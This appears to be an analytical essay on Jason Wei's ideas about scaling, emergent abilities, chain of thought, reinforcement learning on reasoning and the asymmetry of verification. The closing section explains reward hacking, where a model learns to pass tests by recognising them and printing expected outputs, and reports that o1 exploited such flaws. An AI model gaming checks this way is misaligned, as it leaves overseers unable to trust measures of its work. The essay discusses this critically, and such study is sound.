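If the loss falls so smoothly, why do some abilities appear suddenly? Wei answers with a piece of bookkeeping. The total loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, so it is also a weighted sum of the losses on each task:

total loss = w₁ × (grammar loss) + w₂ × (sentiment loss) + … + w₃ × (maths loss) + …

Each task's weight is its share of the tokens. When the total falls from 4 to 3, grammar may already have been nearly perfect, and most of the improvement may come from harder tasks.

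If maths has a weight of 0.001 and its loss falls from 4 to 1, the typical probability of the right token rises from about 0.02 to 0.37, which any user would notice. But the total loss falls by only 0.001 × 3 = 0.003, which is too small to see on a curve that goes from 4 to 3.

The sum is therefore consistent with hidden jumps, but also with maths improving steadily or getting worse by the same amount. Saturation could explain why grammar would stop improving, but not why maths would start improving, let alone suddenly. At Stanford, a listener asked Wei whether anything in the loss during the flat stretch had hinted at the later rise. He said he hadn't noticed anything, and that he lacked models at many of the sizes in between.

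Wei's weights are placeholders. In the blog post, each is 10⁻¹⁰, so it would take ten billion tasks for them to add up to 1. In the September slides, they range from a thousandth to a millionth, and Wei's slides on scaling paradigms have a third set. Real weights would be hard to measure because one token can belong to several tasks. Predicting "Hunter" in the Biden sentence requires both a fact and the grammatical knowledge that a surname comes next. The later slides also replace loss with accuracy, which is strange because the scaling laws are about loss and Wei's critics attribute many of the jumps to accuracy metrics.

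Eric Michaud and colleagues supplied some of what is missing in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They assume that a model's knowledge comes in many separate pieces, that it learns each piece all at once, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. They also assume that usefulness falls off as a power law, so that the k-th piece matters for a share of tokens proportional to k^−(1+α). After a model has learned n pieces, the avoidable loss that remains comes from all the others:

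remaining loss ∝ Σ k^−(1+α) over all k > n ≈ n^−α / α

This is again a power law, a smooth curve made up of thousands of sudden steps, each smaller than the last. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on artificial puzzles with these frequencies, and the networks learned individual puzzles abruptly while the average loss fell smoothly. In real language models, they found that the loss dropped sharply on some tokens as the models got larger and declined gradually on others, perhaps because those depend on many pieces.

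That is a proper explanation if the assumptions hold. It also fits Wei's guess about rare facts, since a larger model gets further down the list. But nobody can use it to forecast a particular ability without knowing the list, and answering an exam question probably requires many pieces at once.

Another approach forecasts benchmark scores without using the loss. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted scores directly to the training budget. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks. This is encouraging for tasks on which scores have begun to rise, but if every model so far scores at chance on a task, there is no trend to fit.

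### "All that glisters is not glib"

Wei applies the same kind of decomposition to a single prompt to explain why a bigger model sometimes does worse. The prompt is an instruction to repeat "all that glisters is not glib", followed by the same sentence without its last word, so the right answer is "glib". An extra-small model gets it right, a small one gets it wrong and a large one gets it right, so the plot of accuracy against size is U-shaped.

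He splits the prompt into three subtasks:

| Model | Can repeat text | Knows the quotation | Follows the instruction | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | Yes | No | No | glib |
| Small | Yes | Yes | No | gold |
| Large | Yes | Yes | Yes | glib |

The extra-small model copies because it can't do anything else. The small model has learned the proverb, which interferes with copying. The large model has also learned the proverb, but it follows the instruction. The overall score therefore dips at the small model, even though performance on each subtask never declines with size.

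Wei's explanation is neat, and it makes a useful point about extrapolation, since anyone who had tested only the two smaller models would have predicted that the large one would fail. But Wei sketches the three subtask curves without measuring them. The table also depends on the assumption that knowing the proverb overrides copying until the model can follow instructions. If copying overrode the proverb instead, the same three columns would produce no dip. Somebody could check by giving each model the bare proverb to complete and a nonsense sentence to repeat.

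Better evidence that such dips can be temporary comes from *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*. Wei and three colleagues tested PaLM on eleven tasks that had won a competition for finding cases where larger models do worse, using up to five times the compute of the models in the competition. Performance fell and then rose with scale on six of the tasks and kept falling on only four, and the earlier points could not have shown which tasks would recover.

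### Loss as a yardstick in 2026

If predicting text well requires many skills, a model with a lower loss should generally be more capable. In late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers use perplexity to compare their models and to set shared safety limits. He argued that the many other methods in use are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. His argument is close to Wei's first two intuitions, but he adds a policy proposal.

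Pachocki also published OpenAI's own losses, measured as the logarithm of perplexity. They fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, describes the abilities that appeared as the losses fell, first fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity, then results on open maths problems. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, explain that the test text came from OpenAI's own codebase. The weighted sum therefore gives most of its weight to programming and very little to history or Spanish.

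Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling paper, is now chief science officer at Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after this first stage of training. His main objection was that it misses the second stage, reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures Kaplan used. They set OpenAI's published losses against Anthropic's internal version of an index that merges many benchmarks:

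| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with practically no change in loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of that gain. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet showed a smaller gain, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with nearly identical losses.

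Another pair in the table supports Wei's view better. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scores ten points higher. Faisal reports that Kaplan sums this up by saying a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do but not the most. That seems about right, since a good predictor is at least fairly capable and later training can make it much more so.

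Kaplan also objected to using loss as a target. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he warned that a developer could change its training to worsen the reported loss without weakening the model. He also thought that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Neither objection counts against loss as a measure when nobody has a reason to manipulate it. In Du and colleagues' experiments, loss tracked test scores well, but all the models had learned from the same data, and none had been through a second stage of training that could make loss and scores diverge.

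The timing of OpenAI's progress shows the same difficulty. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz observes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and reasoning. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the best score on its capability index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Cotra and Denain calculate that since early 2026 the loss has fallen about seven times as fast as before, by 0.156 a year compared with 0.022.

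Some of that acceleration might come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though he doubts it himself. Even a real acceleration wouldn't test the scaling law, because the horizontal axis is the release date and developers keep finding ways to get a lower loss from the same compute. Faisal reports that Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

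To isolate the effect of next-word prediction, a developer would have to take several models with different losses, give them identical reinforcement learning and the same thinking time on the test, and compare the results. No such comparison is public for the largest models. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 is a rough substitute, since they also differ in size, data and later training. The 6 points a year for models without reasoning don't isolate the effect either, because developers also improved the later training of those models and may have used text written by reasoning models. And if Pachocki is right that the other methods use what models learn from prediction, reinforcement learning may achieve more when it starts from a better predictor. The two effects would then multiply, and no single share of o3's 149 points could be credited to next-word prediction.

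## From late 2024: giving models time to think

A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token it writes, about two arithmetic operations per parameter, but some tokens are far harder than others. Wei gives three examples in his blog post. After "a researcher at OpenAI working on large language", almost anybody would guess "models". After "Jason Wei's favorite color is", a stranger can only name a popular colour. The last example is a multiple-choice question that asks for the square of ((8−2)×3+4)³/8:

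```
(8 − 2) × 3 + 4 = 22
22³ / 8 = 10,648 / 8 = 1,331
1,331² = 1,771,561
```

That is option C. A model that answers immediately has to do all of this within one token's worth of calculation. (Wei's options make it a little easier than it looks. Since 1,331 ends in 1, so does its square, and only option C ends in 1.)

The colour and the exam answer are hard to predict for different reasons, but the loss doesn't distinguish between them. A model that spreads its probability evenly over ten colours has a loss of 2.30, and thinking won't help, because the text doesn't contain the information. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the three exam options has a loss of 1.10, but the question contains everything needed to answer it, so a model that did the sums could bring that loss close to zero.

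### Chain of thought

Wei's first remedy changed only the prompt. An ordinary few-shot prompt gives example questions with their answers, while a chain-of-thought prompt also includes the steps leading to each answer. In his January 2023 lecture for Stanford CS25, Wei gave the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys six more. An OpenAI model got the final number of apples wrong when its prompt gave only answers, but when the prompt included the steps, the model wrote out its own and got the number right.

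Wei and eight colleagues had introduced the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). The largest PaLM model solved about 18% of a set of school maths problems when given ordinary examples, and 57% when given eight worked examples. The previous best was 55%, from a GPT-3 model that researchers had fine-tuned on thousands of such problems and paired with a second model to rank its answers.

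Wei's comparison with answering a maths question in half a second suggests that thinking time helps simply because the model needs more calculation. He also suggested in the lecture that a model has picked up many small skills and can combine them if it takes one step at a time. For example, it may never have practised following walking directions, but it can add five when somebody takes five steps forward.

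The 2022 paper included a test that helps choose between these explanations. Wei and his colleagues had the model write a row of dots before its answer, about as long as the equation it would have needed. The dots gave it extra tokens to calculate with but nothing useful to read back, and it did no better than with an ordinary prompt. So the content of the steps matters, and "time to think" is a slightly misleading name. Small models didn't benefit from real steps either. Wei said they tended to repeat themselves or never reach an answer.

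### Training on the model's own reasoning

In a lecture at the University of Pennsylvania on November 20, 2024, Wei presented a more ambitious remedy. He argued that next-word prediction might in principle lead to very general intelligence, but that some words take too much work for a model to produce straight away. Chain-of-thought prompting gives the model room to do that work. But a prompted model draws on the reasoning it has read, and most reasoning on the internet consists of tidy solutions that people wrote up after solving the problem.

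Wei wants models to learn the "inner stream of thought" that comes before a write-up. In his slides on scaling paradigms, he imagines somebody wondering which approach to take, deciding that the first one seems wrong, trying another and then settling on an answer. Since people rarely publish this, a model can't learn much of it by predicting text. He therefore proposes letting the model produce its own chains of thought and training it by reinforcement learning on the results.

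Wei doesn't measure how rare such text is, and some certainly exists, for example in forum threads. But published solutions usually leave out the false starts, so a model trained on them gets little practice at detecting its own mistakes.

OpenAI hasn't published the exact method behind o1, but a common form of this training works as follows. The model makes, say, 64 attempts at a problem with a known answer. Each attempt scores 1 if it ends in the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. The training procedure then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable. Nobody has to write out a good solution, but the model does have to succeed occasionally. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

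chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^64

At p = 0.05 this is 96%. At p = 0.001 it is only 6%, and on the other 94% of such problems all the attempts score the same, so the model learns nothing from them. A better next-word predictor starts with a higher p, so it can learn from harder problems.

Wei makes the same point about getting started in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*. He thinks imitation is useful until the model can solve some problems, but that the model should then learn from its own attempts, because its strengths differ from those of the people it was copying. He applies this to his own career too, concluding that he would never surpass other researchers by copying them.

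### The o1 results

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives results for o1 on AIME, a difficult American maths exam for high school students. Accuracy rose smoothly with both the amount of reinforcement learning and the time the model spent thinking about each answer. This is what Wei means by a second way of scaling. Both plots show compute on a logarithmic axis, so equal gains in accuracy require multiplying the compute, much as with next-word prediction.

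| Model and method | Average AIME score, 2024 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 12% |
| o1, one attempt | 74% |
| o1, most common answer from 64 attempts | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 attempts as ranked by a trained scorer | 93% |

The jump from 12% to 74% comes from both kinds of scaling, since o1 had extra training and also thought for longer. The lower rows add only computation at answering time, and they use a lot of it. Making 64 times as many attempts raised the score by nine points.

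The gains also varied a lot by subject. On a set of expert-level science questions, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics, but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. This roughly fits Wei's three kinds of token if the physics questions need more calculation and the biology questions more recall, though OpenAI didn't test this explanation. People comparing answers preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o by a wide margin for maths and programming, but not for some writing tasks.

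Outsiders can't easily check whether o1 learned the inner stream of thought that Wei describes, because OpenAI shows users only a summary that the model writes. It did publish a few chains of thought as examples. In explaining why it hides the rest, OpenAI said that the raw text could reveal a model's intentions, as long as nobody trains the model to make that text look acceptable. It also cited competitive advantage as a reason.

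### Finding a solution and checking it

OpenAI's other experiment was on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. A version of o1 with further training in programming wrote many candidate programs for each problem and could submit 50 of them. Selecting the 50 with test cases and a trained scorer earned 213 points, while selecting them at random would have earned 156 on average. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362 without any selection, which was above the gold medal threshold.

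So the model could often write a winning program but couldn't tell which one it was, though the contest's own grader easily could. Wei calls this the asymmetry of verification, meaning that some solutions are much easier to check than to find. In his November slides, he applies the idea to a model's own reasoning. A model filling in a sudoku or writing a poem to fit certain constraints can propose something, check it and try again within one chain of thought.

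In July 2025, Wei turned the idea into a claim about training. If a developer can check solutions automatically, the check can supply the score for reinforcement learning. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, concludes that a task is easier to train AI on the more verifiable it is, and that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to check. Another version of the post calls this the verifier's rule. It has five conditions, which a geometry problem from the post meets much better than its example of a novel diet:

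| Condition | Fit 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger one | Find the healthiest diet |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Only in part |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | No, it takes years |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Only with many volunteers |
| The check closely tracks quality | Yes | No, other habits affect health |
| Solutions can be ranked from worse to better | Yes, by size | Roughly |

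Preparation can make a task easier to check, such as writing an answer key for a maths contest or a good set of test cases for a program. But an answer key can stop working as models improve. Wei had long used a benchmark called Natural Questions, until GPT-4 became so good that when its answer differed from the key, the key was more likely to be wrong.

Wei supports the rule by observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. This is weak evidence, because he also says benchmarks that are hard to check rarely become popular, which leaves hardly any for comparison. A fair test would need tasks of similar difficulty that differ mainly in how easy they are to check.

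The rule also depends heavily on the word "solvable". A computer can check a proposed pair of prime factors of a 600-digit number almost instantly, but when both primes are large, finding them is so hard that much of the internet's encryption has relied on it, even though a solution certainly exists. Checking a guess that is off by one digit doesn't reveal that it is close, so the task fails the fifth condition. Wei says the rule doesn't cover how long AI will take, so no unsolved problem can refute it. But he expects AI to solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions "in the next few years".

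His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has found new solutions in mathematics and engineering, including for the hexagon problem. It has a language model propose many candidate programs, scores them automatically and feeds the best ones back for another round. Because the language model doesn't change, AlphaEvolve is good evidence that easy checking helps in searching for solutions, but weaker evidence about how easily a model can be trained.

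In *Rethinking verifiability*, Kim usefully distinguishes two situations. Sometimes the problem someone wants to solve comes with its own check, like a coding task with tests. In other cases, such as competition maths, developers have a collection of related problems whose answers they can check only because somebody has already solved them. A model trained on the collection still has to apply what it learned to new problems that have no answer key. Wei partly recognises this when he says that nobody minds if a system "overfits" to a valuable unsolved problem.

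### The jagged edge

Wei expected the rule to produce a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much better at tasks that are easy to check. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, traces the term to a study co-authored by Ethan Mollick, which describes how AI does some tasks very easily and fails at others that seem about equally hard to people. o1 was an early example. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* contrasts its impressive exam scores with its modest scores on ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles that most people find easy.

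In autumn 2025, Wei made this one of three main ideas in a talk to the Stanford AI Club. He argued against a "fast takeoff", in which AI suddenly becomes superhuman at everything, saying that AI improves at different rates on different tasks. According to My Studies in the Age of AI's *AI in 2025*, he expected the fastest progress on tasks that are digital, easy for people or rich in data. *3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, another summary, adds an exception for tasks with one clear measure of success, where a system can generate its own data by practising, as AlphaZero did with board games.

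Wei's favourite example of an embarrassing AI mistake doesn't fit these rules of thumb very well. He said that for a long time ChatGPT kept answering that 9.11 was greater than 9.9. Comparing two decimals is a digital task that is easy for people and trivial to check.

*Asymmetry of Verification*, the venture capital firm Founder Collective's essay on the talk, argues that ease of checking explains the whole jagged edge, but its own example suggests otherwise. It says that translating into Tlingit, an Alaskan language, is easy for a native speaker but that AI is stuck because there is so little data. A native speaker could also check a translation quickly. There are few such speakers and few texts, so the shortage of data explains much of AI's difficulty. The essay also objects that Wei ignores tasks such as investing, where feedback takes years, but his second condition and his diet example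 both concern how long feedback takes.

Wei's observation that AI improves unevenly across tasks is stronger than the argument against a fast takeoff that rests on it. *My Studies in the Age of AI* reports that Wei thought AI research might be automated by 2027, while plumbing and hairdressing would stay hard to automate. If AI took over the research that improves AI, progress could become very fast on many tasks and still be uneven. Wei's argument does count against the idea that AI will overtake people at everything on a single date.

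### Proofs and loopholes

Mathematics may support the rule. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's newest models have produced results on open problems, and proofs written in the language Lean are unusually easy to check because a computer checks each step.

A proof in Lean meets Wei's first condition and very nearly meets the fourth, because Lean accepts only valid steps. Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so people still have to do that. The fifth condition is harder to meet, because a model working on an open problem gets no score for a partial proof.

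A developer can get around this by training a model on thousands of other problems and using the share it solves as the gradual score that Wei wanted. Another way is to split a long proof into smaller statements that Lean can check separately. The fifth condition is therefore probably too strict if it applies only to the final problem.

A more serious problem concerns the fourth condition, which Wei calls "low noise". Random mistakes in a check do limited harm because they average out over many attempts, but a loophole does not average out. Suppose a set of tests accepts any program that recognises the tests and prints the expected results. For programs written by ordinary programmers, passing might still track quality almost perfectly. But reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes, so a model that happens to find the loophole will use it more and more, and passing becomes a worse measure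 of quality as training goes on. OpenAI had already seen o1 exploit flaws of this kind, known as reward hacking, in its 2024 safety tests.
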